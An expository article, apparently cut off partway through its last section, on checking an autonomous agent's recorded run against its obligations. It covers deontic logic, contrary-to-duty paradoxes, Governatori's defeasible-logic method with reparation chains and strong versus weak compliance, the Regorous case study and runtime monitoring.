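# Checking whether an agent's recorded run complies with its obligations

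## Traces, norms and duties that arise from violations

Compliance checking means deciding, from a record of conduct, whether that conduct followed a set of rules. An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Another program can do much of the checking if the record and the rules both have an exact form. For the rules, that form comes largely from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951. One of the hardest problems in the field concerns duties that arise only because someone has broken another duty. Rulebooks for software agents contain many of these duties because the people who write them expect things to go wrong.

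A *state* is the set of facts true at one step of a run, and a *trace* is the sequence of states that the run passed through. For example, if an assistant that handles customer accounts reads a customer's file and logs the reading while a support ticket is open, the state at that step is {ticket open, file read, reading logged}. Any fact outside the set counts as false at that step. The choice of which facts to record therefore matters, because the trace can't show whether the assistant sent an email if nobody arranged to record it.

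A trace covers one run. Together with the norms, it is enough to check whether the agent complied in that run, but not to prove that it would comply in every possible run. For example, if a rule forbids reading a file without an open ticket, an agent that happened to find a ticket open every time it read a file has complied, but the trace doesn't show what it would have done had the ticket been missing. Proving compliance in every run requires a model of the agent and its surroundings from which all possible runs can be derived, and checking them all can take a great deal of computation. Such a proof covers only the model, and *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken's survey of deontic logic and its uses in computing, points out that real systems deviate from their specifications and that outside factors also cause errors. The survey adds that in some settings the main concern is to detect bad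 behaviour rather than prevent it. A library database, for instance, has to be able to record that a book is overdue, although the library's rule is that borrowers return books within three weeks.

### Obligation and violation

A *norm* is a rule saying under what conditions something is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Logicians write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and define the other two notions from it, in a scheme that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls traditional:

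- *p* is forbidden when its negation is obligatory: O¬*p*.
- *p* is permitted when its negation is not obligatory: ¬O¬*p*.

A checker can use the last line as a default, so that any action no norm forbids is allowed. Von Wright himself later questioned this, because some authorities issue explicit permissions as well as commands, and an action may then be neither commanded, forbidden nor permitted. The default treats such an action as permitted, which is convenient for software but may not be what the author of the rules intended.

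An *obligation in force* is one that binds the agent at a given step because its conditions hold and it has not ended. The agent violates it when the obligatory thing fails to happen. In symbols, a violation is O*p* together with ¬*p*, which are consistent. Deontic logic grew out of the logic of necessity, in which *p* is true if it is necessary. But "the agent ought to log the reading" does not imply that the agent logged it. In the usual semantics, O*p* is true in our world when *p* holds in all the *acceptable* worlds, those in which everyone meets the obligations that hold in ours. Our world need not be one of them, so O*p* can be true while *p* is false. An early system that Ernst Mally published in 1926 failed on this point because it made O*p* equivalent to *p*.

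Alan Ross Anderson offered another definition in the 1950s that is closer to what a checker does. He introduced a constant *v*, meaning "a violation of the norms has occurred", and defined "*p* is obligatory" as "necessarily, if *p* fails then *v* is true". On this view, a violation is a fact about a state, and a program can look for it like any other fact.

Violating an obligation is different from having obligations that conflict. Someone who promises one friend that he will come to a meeting and promises another that he will stay away seems to have two obligations, O*p* and O¬*p*, and he will violate one of them whatever he does. *Standard deontic logic*, the benchmark system of the field, excludes such pairs by axiom. Many philosophers think it should not, but the exclusion matters for what follows.

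### Duties that depend on a condition

Few obligations bind at every step. A *conditional obligation* comes into force only when a stated condition holds. For example, if the agent reads a file, it must log the reading. We can write "if *p*, then *q* is obligatory" as O(*p* → *q*), with the whole conditional under the operator, or as *p* → O*q*, with only the consequence under it. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, prefer the second, because the first does not let us derive the obligation O*q* from the fact *p*. Given O(read → log) and the fact that the agent read the file, we still cannot derive that the agent now ought to make a log entry.

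A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a conditional obligation that, as van der Torre and Tan describe it, is in force only if another obligation has been violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples, such as that you should apologise if you have hurt your friend and must pay a fine if you return library books late. Such obligations are needed because people sometimes neglect their primary duties, and what they do next still matters.

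In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed how poorly the existing logic coped with duties of this kind. His example runs as follows.

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Nearly everyone agrees that these four statements are consistent, since they describe an ordinary lapse, and independent, meaning that none follows from the others. A faithful translation into logic should preserve both properties.

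Standard deontic logic adds a few principles to ordinary propositional logic, and three of them do the work here. Under axiom K, if O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, then O*q*. Under axiom D, if O*p*, then not O¬*p*; this is the ban on conflicts. The third principle, RM, is a derived rule: if *p* logically implies *q*, then O*p* implies O*q*. Write *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them". The most literal translation gives O*g*, O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O¬*t* and ¬*g*, and the trouble comes quickly:

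- From O(*g* → *t*) and O*g*, by K, we get O*t*. Jones ought to tell them.
- From ¬*g* → O¬*t* and ¬*g*, by plain propositional reasoning, we get O¬*t*. Jones ought not to tell them.
- From O*t*, by D, we get that O¬*t* is false, which contradicts the line before.

Giving up axiom D removes the formal contradiction, but both O*t* and O¬*t* remain derivable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in every system of this family, a single such pair makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. A checker built on such a system would therefore report a violation whatever Jones did next.

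The literal translation puts the operator outside the conditional in one of sentences 2 and 3 and inside it in the other. A natural repair is to write both the same way.

| Sentence | Literal | Operator outside in both | Operator inside in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*g* | O*g* | O*g* |
| 2 | O(*g* → *t*) | O(*g* → *t*) | *g* → O*t* |
| 3 | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* |
| 4 | ¬*g* | ¬*g* | ¬*g* |
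| Result | inconsistent | 3 follows from 1 | 2 follows from 4 |

Both repairs are consistent, but neither keeps the sentences independent. In propositional logic, *p* → *q* is true whenever *p* is false. With the operator outside, *g* therefore implies ¬*g* → ¬*t*, and by RM the duty to go implies O(¬*g* → ¬*t*). But *g* also implies ¬*g* → *t*, so the same duty yields the opposite instruction, and the sentence meant to guide Jones after his lapse adds nothing to the duty to go. Worse, O*t* is still derivable in this version while O¬*t* is not, so a checker would report a violation because Jones failed to announce a visit he never made.

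With the operator inside, the verdict on Jones is correct, since O¬*t* holds and O*t* does not. But sentence 2 is now true merely because Jones stayed at home, as is "if Jones goes, he ought to burn the house down". Furbach and colleagues ran a variant of the puzzle, about stealing and punishment, through an automated theorem prover called Hyper, which found the literal version inconsistent. To test independence, they replaced one sentence in the set with its negation and had Hyper look for a contradiction, which would show that the replaced sentence followed from the rest. They still favour the version with the operator inside. That choice is defensible for judging a given state, but the version does not capture what the norms mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports almost universal agreement, rare in the field, that no combination of a one-place "ought" and the ordinary arrow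 can express sentence 3 faithfully.

### What a record settles

Much of the later work replaces the arrow with a two-place operator, O(*q*/*p*), read "given *p*, it ought to be that *q*". Such work must then settle when one may *detach*, or derive, a plain obligation from a conditional one. *Factual detachment* derives O*q* from O(*q*/*p*) and the fact that *p*. *Deontic detachment* derives O*q* from O(*q*/*p*) and the obligation O*p*. Deriving Chisholm's contradiction requires both rules, one for each half, and most authors restrict or reject one of them.

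A trace checker can hardly do without factual detachment, because it works from recorded facts. *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the standard objection: the mere fact that someone *will* do wrong, even while he can still avoid it, would already oblige him to do some slightly milder wrong. A common restriction is therefore to detach a duty only when its condition is settled, meaning that nobody can alter it any more. The objection seems to lose most of its force when the facts come from a record. If the trace shows the agent reading a file at step 2, the reading is settled by step 3, and a duty to notify the customer can come into force without raising the paradox.

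Dating duties can also keep them from conflicting. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the puzzle, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, fail to turn up, and ought to apologise on Saturday. The duties to help and to apologise concern different days, so they don't conflict. This doesn't work as easily in every case. Jones would presumably telephone his neighbours before setting out, so the duty about telling them falls due before the duty to go. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot devised a version with no sequence of events: there ought to be no dogs in the neighbourhood, if there are no dogs there ought to be no warning signs, if there are dogs there ought to be signs, and there are dogs.

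In James Forrester's gentle murder paradox, from 1984, the duties apply at the same moment. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently, and he does murder him. Smith therefore ought to murder Jones gently. Since a gentle murder is a murder, rule RM turns this into a duty to murder Jones, which contradicts the first premise. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, finds no consensus on how to resolve the paradox after almost forty years.

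### A case from the EU AI Act

Legislators often write contrary-to-duty obligations. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers to ensure that their "high-risk" AI systems meet certain requirements. Under Article 20(1), providers who "consider or have reason to consider" that a system they have put on the market does not conform must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, puts the provision in Chisholm's form: a system ought to comply; if it does not comply, the provider ought to take corrective action; if it complies, the provider must not take corrective action; and the system does not comply.

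The meaning of the third of those sentences depends on whether it says "must not" or "need not". If a provider recalls a system that is sound, out of caution, the recall is a violation under "must not take corrective action" but merely unnecessary under "need not". According to a footnote in the paper, "need not" may be the better reading, and by common sense it surely is.

Lawniczak also notes that the duty depends on whether the provider believes, or has grounds to believe, that the product is defective, rather than on the defect itself. If a product is faulty but the provider has no reason to suspect this, the provider has breached the primary obligation but does not yet have a duty to correct the fault. A provider with good reason to suspect a sound product has to act even though nothing was violated. Article 20 therefore fits the contrary-to-duty pattern only when the suspicion is correct,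 and a trace that records the state of the product but not the provider's evidence cannot show whether the duty was ever in force. Someone also has to translate "immediately" into a number of steps before a program can apply it.

### Two norms and six runs

An invented example avoids these uncertainties and is small enough to follow by hand. The customer-service agent from the beginning works under two norms.

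**Norm 1.** The agent must not read a customer's file without an open ticket. If it does, it must notify the customer within two steps. If it doesn't notify the customer in time, it must suspend itself at the next step.

**Norm 2.** The agent must log every reading in the same step. Nothing compensates for a missing entry.

"Within two steps" means no later than the second step after the reading. If an unauthorised reading occurs at step 2, the notice is due by step 4. If no notice has gone out by then, suspension is due at step 5.

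Norm 1 is a chain of a prohibition that applies only while no ticket is open, a contrary-to-duty obligation to notify, and a second contrary-to-duty obligation, suspension, that applies if the first is violated. Notification and suspension are also *compensating duties*, which means that, by stipulation, fulfilling one of them compensates for the violation that triggered it. Whether compensation is enough depends on the standard of compliance. Strong compliance requires a trace with no violations, while weak compliance requires only that the agent has compensated for every violation.

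Norm 2 has no such chain, but it can raise a small version of Forrester's problem. It covers every reading, permitted or not, so an agent that reads without a ticket does something forbidden and, at the same step, has a duty to log it. Writing that duty as "the agent ought to read and log" would imply, by RM, that the agent ought to read. The example avoids this by treating the reading and the log entry as separate facts and making only the entry obligatory.

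All six runs concern the same customer and the same file.

| Run | Ticket | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | reads, logs | – | – | – |
| B | none | reads, logs | – | notifies | – |
| C | none | reads, logs | – | – | suspends itself |
| D | none | reads | – | notifies | – |
| E | none | reads, logs | – | no record | no record |
| F | none | reads, logs | reads, logs | notifies | – |

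A dash marks a step at which the agent does nothing that the norms mention. The agent also does nothing that they mention at step 1 in any run, or at step 6, where every record except run E's ends. Run E's record stops after step 3 and matches run B's in every state up to that point. Run D is the same as run B except that it lacks the log entry at step 2. In run F, the agent reads the file twice but sends only one notice, and Norm 1 does not specify whether one notice is enough for two readings.

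## Working out which obligations are in force, then judging the trace

In both run A and run B, the agent reads the file at step 2 and logs the read. An open ticket entitles it to do so in run A, but there is no ticket in run B. A checker that examines only the read cannot distinguish the two runs. It must first work out which obligations are in force at step 2, then compare them with what the agent did.

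Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo, Shazia Sadiq and Mustafa Hashmi have developed this approach since the mid-2000s, mostly for businesses. Their traces record, task by task, how a company handled a single case, such as a complaint. The method should carry over to software agents without much change, because it requires only a sequence of states and a set of norms.

### The case for deriving obligations first

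Many laws have exceptions. Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids anyone to engage in credit activities without a licence, sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units, and then lists cases where no licence is needed. A record showing that somebody lent money therefore does not settle whether they broke the Act. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) encode the section as a general prohibition plus a permission for licence holders that overrides it.

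A single exception can be written into the prohibition itself, as in Norm 1, which forbids reading without an open ticket. Suppose the company then bans reading any file under a legal hold, even with a ticket, and later exempts the agents that work for its lawyers. The author would have to rewrite the prohibition's condition each time, and after a few dozen changes hardly anyone could match the formula with the rulebook. It is easier to add each provision as a separate rule and state which rules it overrides. Legislators often draft this way too, so a checker built on separate rules can report which provision a verdict rests on.

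Permissions are another reason to work out which obligations are in force before judging the trace. Nobody can violate a permission, but permissions cancel prohibitions and can also be conditions of duties. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) gives the example of a restaurant with permission to sell alcohol, which must display its licence and pay a fine if it does not. The checker has to derive the permission before it can find the duty to display the licence.

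When something normally ought to happen and doesn't, the case may be an exception or a violation. Van der Torre (2013), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, calls deciding which it is the diagnostic problem of defeasible deontic logic. He treats the case as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the general one, because criminals should have as few chances as possible to excuse themselves by claiming their situation was exceptional. To apply this principle, a checker has to look for an overriding obligation among the other norms.

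To find a violation, one has to derive from the norms and the facts an obligation to do the contrary of what the agent does. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024), a work on logics of agents who "see to it that" something is the case, explains why testing the norms and the record for contradictions fails. If Jade ought to drive on the left and drives on the right, she is breaking the rule, but the test finds no contradiction because an obligation is consistent with its violation.

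These points make a strong case for deriving obligations as a separate stage. Governatori goes further and argues, using an example from privacy law, that the temporal logic many monitors use cannot properly express such norms.

### State and Force

Governatori defines two functions of a trace *t* and a step *n*. State(*t*, *n*) is the set of facts true at that step, and Force(*t*, *n*) is the set of obligations in force then. Both sets contain *literals*, which are simple facts or their negations. For example, if log is in Force(*t*, 2), the agent ought to log something at step 2, and if log is in State(*t*, 2), the agent did log something at that step.

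The prohibition on reading the file puts ¬read into Force, and ¬read belongs to the state whenever read does not.

Comparing the two sets one step at a time is enough only for obligations that last a single step. Most last longer, and they differ in what the agent has to do in that time. In the table, *o* is the content of the obligation, and *n* and *m* are the first and last steps at which it is in force.

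| Type | In force | The agent violates it if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | at step *n* only | *o* ∉ State(*t*, *n*) | acknowledging a complaint made by telephone, immediately |
| Achievement, non-preemptive | from *n* to *m* | *o* ∉ State(*t*, *k*) for every *k* from *n* to *m* | acknowledging an emailed complaint within two working days |
| Achievement, preemptive | from *n* to *m* | *o* ∉ State(*t*, *k*) for every *k* up to *m* | reporting a movement of cash before it takes place |
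| Maintenance | from *n* to *m* | *o* ∉ State(*t*, *k*) for at least one *k* from *n* to *m* | not pursuing a customer for a sum that is still in dispute |
| Perdurant | from *n* to *m*, with a deadline *d* in between | *o* ∉ State(*t*, *k*) for every *k* up to *d* | acknowledging a complaint even after the time limit has passed |

The examples come from Australian law. The cash report is from a 2006 Act against money laundering, and the others are from the telecommunications industry's 2012 consumer code.

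An achievement obligation requires the agent to do something at least once before a deadline, while a maintenance obligation requires it to keep something true the whole time the obligation is in force. An achievement obligation is preemptive if the agent can fulfil it before it comes into force. The duty to report cash is preemptive because a traveller can report the cash before the duty arises, but the duty to acknowledge a complaint is not, because a company cannot acknowledge a complaint it has not received.

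A perdurant obligation stays in force after it is violated, so an agent that misses the deadline must still do what was originally required and also owes any penalty for lateness. Governatori's formula for this type requires only that the agent has not yet acted by *some* step strictly between *n* and *m*. Taken literally, that would put an agent in violation for not acting at once. His explanation makes clear that the step is the deadline, and the table follows the explanation.

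In the customer-service agent's norms, the prohibition in Norm 1 is a maintenance obligation that lasts as long as no ticket is open. The duty to notify is a non-preemptive achievement obligation, in force for the two steps after the unauthorised reading. Suspension is a punctual obligation, as is logging under Norm 2.

Norm 1 leaves open whether the duty to notify is perdurant. If it is, an agent that misses the deadline must suspend itself and still owes the customer a notice. The verdicts below assume it is not, so suspension replaces the notice. Rules written in ordinary language often leave such questions open, and whoever encodes the rules must then answer them.

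### Rules that defeat other rules

The definitions above take Force as given. To compute it, Governatori and his co-authors use *defeasible logic*, a logic of rules with exceptions. An obligation rule has the form

*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ ⇒_O *c*

and means that if all the conditions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ hold, then *c* is normally obligatory. A permission rule has the same form with P in place of O. There are also *defeaters*, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, customers must normally pay within seven days, and a defeater removes that deadline for premium customers who place special orders. It puts no new duty in its place.

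A *superiority relation* states which rule is the stronger when two of them conflict. To establish that *c* is obligatory, the reasoner

- finds an obligation rule for *c* whose conditions hold;
- collects every rule that speaks against *c*, including permissions to do the opposite;
- checks, for each of those opposing rules, that its conditions fail or that a stronger applicable rule for *c* defeats it.

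The reasoner does not derive an obligation if even one conflicting rule applies and is not defeated. The logic is sceptical in that two conflicting rules cancel each other when both apply and neither is known to be stronger. Suppose one rule forbids vehicles from entering a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If the rules are unranked, then in an emergency the reasoner derives neither the prohibition nor the duty, and a driver may enter or stay out.

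Governatori and colleagues call a permission *weak* if it holds by default, as it does here. A *strong* permission is one that a rule grants. The difference matters when maintaining a rulebook, because adding a prohibition removes a weak permission, while a strong one can survive it. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the rulebook.

The agent's rules about reading and logging look like this:

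- *r*₁: ⇒_O ¬read. The agent must not read the file. The rule has no conditions, so it always applies.
- *r*₂: ticket ⇒_P read. An open ticket permits reading. This rule is stronger than *r*₁.
- *r*₃: read ⇒_O log. If the agent reads the file, it must log the reading.

In run A the ticket is open, so *r*₂ applies and defeats *r*₁, and ¬read never enters Force. In runs B, C and D the condition of *r*₂ fails, so no rule defeats *r*₁ and the prohibition is in force from the first step. We can add the legal hold without changing the first three rules, by adding *r*₄: hold ⇒_O ¬read and stating that *r*₄ is stronger than *r*₂. When a file has both an open ticket and a hold, *r*₂ still applies, but *r*₄ defeats it and the prohibition is in force again.

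### Reparation chains

The rules so far cover what the agent ought to do at the outset. For what it ought to do after a violation, Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced a connective written ⊗. The expression *c*₁ ⊗ *c*₂ ⊗ *c*₃ means that *c*₁ is obligatory. If the agent violates that obligation, *c*₂ becomes obligatory and repairs the violation, and if the agent violates that one too, *c*₃ becomes obligatory and repairs the second violation. With such a *reparation chain*, the first rule turns into the whole of Norm 1:

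*r*₁: ⇒_O ¬read ⊗ notify ⊗ suspend

In a full encoding each link also carries its type and its deadline.

The chain resembles an "or", because the agent satisfies it by meeting any one of its demands, but the order of the demands matters. Read as an ordinary "or", Norm 1 would let the agent choose between respecting the customer's privacy and reading the file and admitting it. Writing the first two demands as "¬read, or if read then notify" does not help, because that formula is equivalent to the plain "or" in classical logic. This is why Governatori and Rotolo needed a new connective. One odd property of it is that nobody can break the norm *A* ⊗ ¬*A*, because failing to do *A* is itself the remedy.

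Governatori and Rotolo regard a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception, a less ideal way of complying that is still available under the norm. An ordinary exception, such as the ticket, removes the duty, but the primary duty remains in force after a violation, so the agent in run B still ought not to have read the file.

The verdict can depend on whether the rules are separate or form a chain. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a contract under which a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5 per cent interest, or else pay 10 per cent. Suppose a customer misses the first two duties and then pays the full amount with 10 per cent interest. She has broken two of the three rules if each duty is a separate rule, but she has complied with the contract if the duties form one chain. Governatori and colleagues think the chain also gives the correct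 legal view.

Contracts and statutes often spread such a chain over several clauses. In *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal Compliance*, an article in the journal issue *Reasoning for Legal AI* (2019), Governatori and Rotolo therefore join the rules before checking compliance. They join two rules when violating the first rule's obligation is one of the second rule's conditions. For example, they combine "given an invoice, pay" and "given an invoice and no payment, pay interest" into "given an invoice, pay; failing that, pay interest". The procedure then deletes the rules that the new chain makes redundant, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Joining has to come before deleting because a redundant rule may still supply a link for another chain. They prove that every rulebook has exactly one such final form.

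Every finished chain ends in the symbol ⊥, which stands for a demand that nobody can meet. A run fails the check if it violates every earlier obligation in a chain, because the reasoner then reaches ⊥. In the article's example, a customer who pays late but with interest fails the check when the rules are separate and passes once they are combined into a chain.

The procedure goes by the form of the rules, so it can wrongly treat a duty that follows a violation as compensation for it. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) allows in a footnote for norms in which the response to a violation does not legally compensate for it. Suppose a further rule tells the agent to alert an administrator whenever a log entry is missing. The procedure would combine this rule with Norm 2 into "log; failing that, alert", and the alert would then count as compensation for the missing entry, although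 under Norm 2 nothing compensates for it. Somebody who knows what the rules are for has to decide which duties compensate.

### Going through a trace step by step

Governatori describes an algorithm that puts these parts together. At each step of a trace, the checker does the following.

1. It updates the facts. Facts from earlier steps carry over unless a new one contradicts them.
2. It passes the facts to the reasoner, which derives the obligations that come into force at this step.
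3. It adds the obligations still pending from the step before.
4. It marks each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending.
5. For each violation, it checks whether the agent has compensated.

The first operation is necessary because business records often list only what each task changed. It should carry over "ticket open", which stays true until somebody closes the ticket, but not "read", which is true only at the step where the reading happens. If "read" carried over too, the checker would find the prohibition broken again at every later step. The six runs avoid this problem because each of their states is already complete.

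Under the third operation, what carries over depends on the type of obligation. According to the article in *Reasoning for Legal AI*, an achievement obligation persists until the agent fulfils it, a conflicting rule ends it, or its deadline passes. A maintenance obligation also persists, but complying at one step does not discharge it early.

In run C, the agent reads without a ticket, sends no notice and suspends itself at step 5. Checking this run uses every part of the algorithm.

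| Step | State | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing relevant | ¬read | ¬read respected so far |
| 2 | read, log | ¬read, log | ¬read violated; log fulfilled |
| 3 | nothing relevant | ¬read, notify | notify pending |
| 4 | nothing relevant | ¬read, notify | notify violated, as its deadline has passed |
| 5 | suspend | ¬read, suspend | suspend fulfilled |
| 6 | nothing relevant | ¬read | no new violation |

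The prohibition remains in force after step 2, because violating it once does not permit the agent to read the file again. The duty to notify takes effect at step 3, after the violation. At the end, the checker has found two violations, the reading and the missing notice, and has to decide whether the agent made up for them.

### Strong and weak compliance

To settle that, Governatori introduces a function Comp, which assigns to each obligation *o* the set of obligations that compensate for its violation. The set may have several members, for instance when an offender has to pay both a fine and damages. His definitions amount to this:

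- An obligation *o* is **compensable** in a trace if Comp(*o*) is not empty and every obligation in it is in force at some step of the trace.
- The agent has **compensated** for *o* if it violated *o* and, for every *o*′ in Comp(*o*), it either did not violate *o*′ or has compensated for *o*′ in turn.

Under these definitions, a trace is weakly compliant exactly when the agent has compensated for every violation in it. Strong compliance still requires that there be no violations, so every strongly compliant trace is also weakly compliant. Elsewhere in the same paper, Governatori calls a whole business process "weakly compliant" if at least one of its possible traces complies, but here the term always applies to a single trace.

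If Comp(*o*) is empty, the condition for "compensated" holds automatically because there is no *o*′ to examine. An agent would then count as having compensated for a violation that has no remedy. Governatori clearly does not intend this, since he writes that some violations are not compensable and that an uncompensated one makes a process non-compliant. The verdicts below therefore also require *o* to be compensable.

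For the customer-service agent, Comp(¬read) = {notify} and Comp(notify) = {suspend}, while Comp(suspend) and Comp(log) are empty. The last column of the table uses a stricter variant, which Governatori also mentions. It drops the words "or has compensated for *o*′ in turn".

| Run | Violations | What compensates | Strongly compliant | Weakly compliant | Weakly compliant, stricter variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
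| A | none | – | yes | yes | yes |
| B | ¬read | the notice at step 4 | no | yes | yes |
| C | ¬read, notify | suspension at step 5 | no | yes | no |
| D | ¬read, log | the notice, for ¬read only | no | no | no |

In run A, the ticket defeats the prohibition, and the agent logs the reading, as *r*₃ requires. In run B, the agent violates ¬read at step 2 and must send a notice at step 3 or 4. It sends one at step 4, so it has violated no obligation in Comp(¬read) and has compensated for the violation.

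Run D shows that a compensation applies only to its own violation. The agent notifies the customer in time, which compensates for the unauthorised reading. But it never logged that reading, and because Comp(log) is empty, nothing it does later can bring the run back into compliance. Without the requirement that *o* be compensable, run D would have passed as weakly compliant.

The verdict on run C depends on whether a compensation may itself be compensated. The run contains two violations, the reading and the missing notice. Comp(notify) contains only suspension, and the agent suspended itself on time, so it compensated for the missing notice. Comp(¬read) contains only notify, which the agent violated, so the reading fails the first alternative in the definition. It satisfies the second, which requires only that the agent compensated for notify. Run C is therefore weakly compliant, but it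 would fail without the second alternative because nothing would make up for the reading.

The chain notation favours the more lenient version, because a third link is added to give the agent another way to return to compliance. For Norm 1, the stricter version may be better, because suspension stops the agent from reading more files, but the customer in run C never learns that it has read theirs. Some critics would say that even run B should not count as compliant.

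### The Regorous study

Governatori reports the main practical test of the method, a study of Regorous, a compliance checker from the Australian research centre NICTA. In May and June 2012, a new version of the Australian telephone industry's consumer code was due to take effect that September, and from April 2013 operators would have to attest each year that they complied with it.

The study covered the section on handling complaints, which has about 100 clauses and relies on about 120 defined terms. Encoding it by hand produced 176 rules, 33 of which only define terms. The rules use 223 distinct atomic propositions.

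A company subject to the code took part. It had no formal description of how it handled complaints, so Governatori's team drew up process models with some of its staff. A process model is a flow chart of tasks and decision points, and each route through it is a possible trace. Regorous generates these traces and applies the algorithm to each. It first checked the company's existing processes and found several areas where they would breach the new code. The company already knew about some of these, and its business analysts accepted the new ones as real breaches. In the second stage, the team changed the processes to comply and designed a few more that the code required.

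Regorous checked five of the six resulting models within seconds. The largest, with 41 tasks and 12 decision points (eleven with two branches and one with three), took about 40 seconds on a laptop with a 2.2 GHz processor.

Those 40 seconds covered many traces. Leaving aside loops and parallel tasks, the twelve decisions allow at most 2¹¹ × 3 = 6,144 combinations, and each further two-way decision can double the number. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) shows that deciding whether every trace of a process complies is coNP-complete even for a single unconditional obligation, provided that arbitrary propositional formulas can express its content and deadline. All known methods for such problems take exponentially growing time in the worst case. Checking one recorded run requires going through the algorithm only once, so the timing gives no reason to expect that check to be slow.

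The study shows that people can encode a real code of conduct in this language and that the checker finds breaches that experienced staff had missed. It provides little evidence of how many breaches the checker overlooks, because Governatori gives no count of the breaches and does not compare the results with an independent audit or another tool. The study also covers only one company in one industry, so it cannot show how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

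Regorous also checked designs, so the study doesn't show whether the company's employees followed them. Governatori proposes applying the same algorithm to logs by replaying each recorded case. There was little research on that use for a long time. *Are We Done with Business Process Compliance*, by Hashmi, Governatori and colleagues, surveyed 79 papers published between 2000 and 2015. It classed 28 per cent as checking at design time, 32 per cent as checking while a process runs, and 10 per cent as auditing afterwards.

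Governatori reports that the encoding needed every feature of the rule language, but its 176 rules contain only seven instances of one rule taking priority over another, so conflicts between rules were rare in this code. The different kinds of deadline seem to have mattered more. The encoding has 90 distinct achievement obligations (41 preemptive and 49 not), 11 maintenance obligations and 5 punctual ones. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) uses the same classification in a health care case study that involves no reasoning about permissions. The types of obligation are clearly useful for texts like these, but the case for priorities and permissions rests more on statutes such as the Credit Act and on the convenience of adding rules without rewriting old ones.

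### What goes into the checker

Even a correct algorithm depends on its rules and its facts, and there is evidence of problems with both. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, point out that every encoding of a legal text is an interpretation of it. They cite an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, the coders produced no identical rules, and only about 3 per cent of their rules matched in meaning. After they agreed on a common vocabulary, between 26 and 53 per cent did. Two competent people can therefore encode the same law differently, and a checker may return different verdicts on the same trace depending on whose encoding it uses.

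Encoding is also slow. Horner and colleagues say that an experienced coder encodes four to five pages a day and that burnout is a serious concern. They had language models from 2024 and 2025 translate part of the complaints section of the same telecommunications code, and compared the output with rules that experts had written. The best configurations reproduced about 69 per cent of the expert rules in full. All the models labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly, so the errors were mostly in the conditions and in how the models divided the text into rules.

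Some of the apparent errors were faults in the expert rules used for comparison. One clause requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who are unhappy with its timetable *or* who ask for urgent treatment. The expert rules left out the second group, so some models lost marks for including it.

The facts can also be wrong. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies a logic of the same family to a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits by default, but a higher-priority rule permits the cube to enter when there is a green sign. If the cube enters unlawfully, a reparation chain obliges the arm to move it out. The reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision and produced a log of which rule had applied and on what facts.

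The reasoner relied on estimates of the cube's position that a learned model derived from camera images. For the version of the agent that discards any plan it expects to break the law, the duty to leave the centre cell came into force 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the cell. In these cases the rules worked as written, but a false entry in State put an obligation into Force that the agent did not have. Waldner and colleagues could count these errors because the simulator provided the cube's true position. An auditor with only the agent's own record would see a violation followed by a repair.

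They also rescored the prohibition on the centre cell under different readings, using the same 400 episodes for each version of the agent. The law-abiding version complied in 65.5 per cent of its episodes when the cube counted as "in" the cell if any part of it crossed the boundary at any point on its path. It complied in 97.8 per cent when only the position of the cube's centre at rest counted.

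## Writing norms as temporal formulas and tracking them with a monitor

Governatori's checker derives the obligations in force and then compares them with what the agent did. In *runtime verification*, the study of how to check programs while they run, people skip the derivation and describe the acceptable runs directly, as patterns over time. A *monitor* then reads the trace step by step and reports whether it still fits the pattern.

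### The case for treating a norm as a pattern

Whether a run complied with a norm depends only on whether the norm allows the run's trace. Two norms that allow the same traces therefore always lead to the same verdict, even if they are worded differently. This means one can treat a norm as the set of traces it allows and describe that set with a formula of temporal logic.

The main advantage is that every step from formula to verdict is mechanical and proved correct. The logic defines exactly when a formula is true of a trace. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) gives an algorithm that turns any such formula into an automaton, and proves that the automaton accepts a finite trace if and only if the formula is true of it. Someone who wants to check the monitor therefore only has to read the formula. Governatori's definitions offer less assurance, since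 his definition of "compensated" needed an extra condition to make run D fail, as it should.

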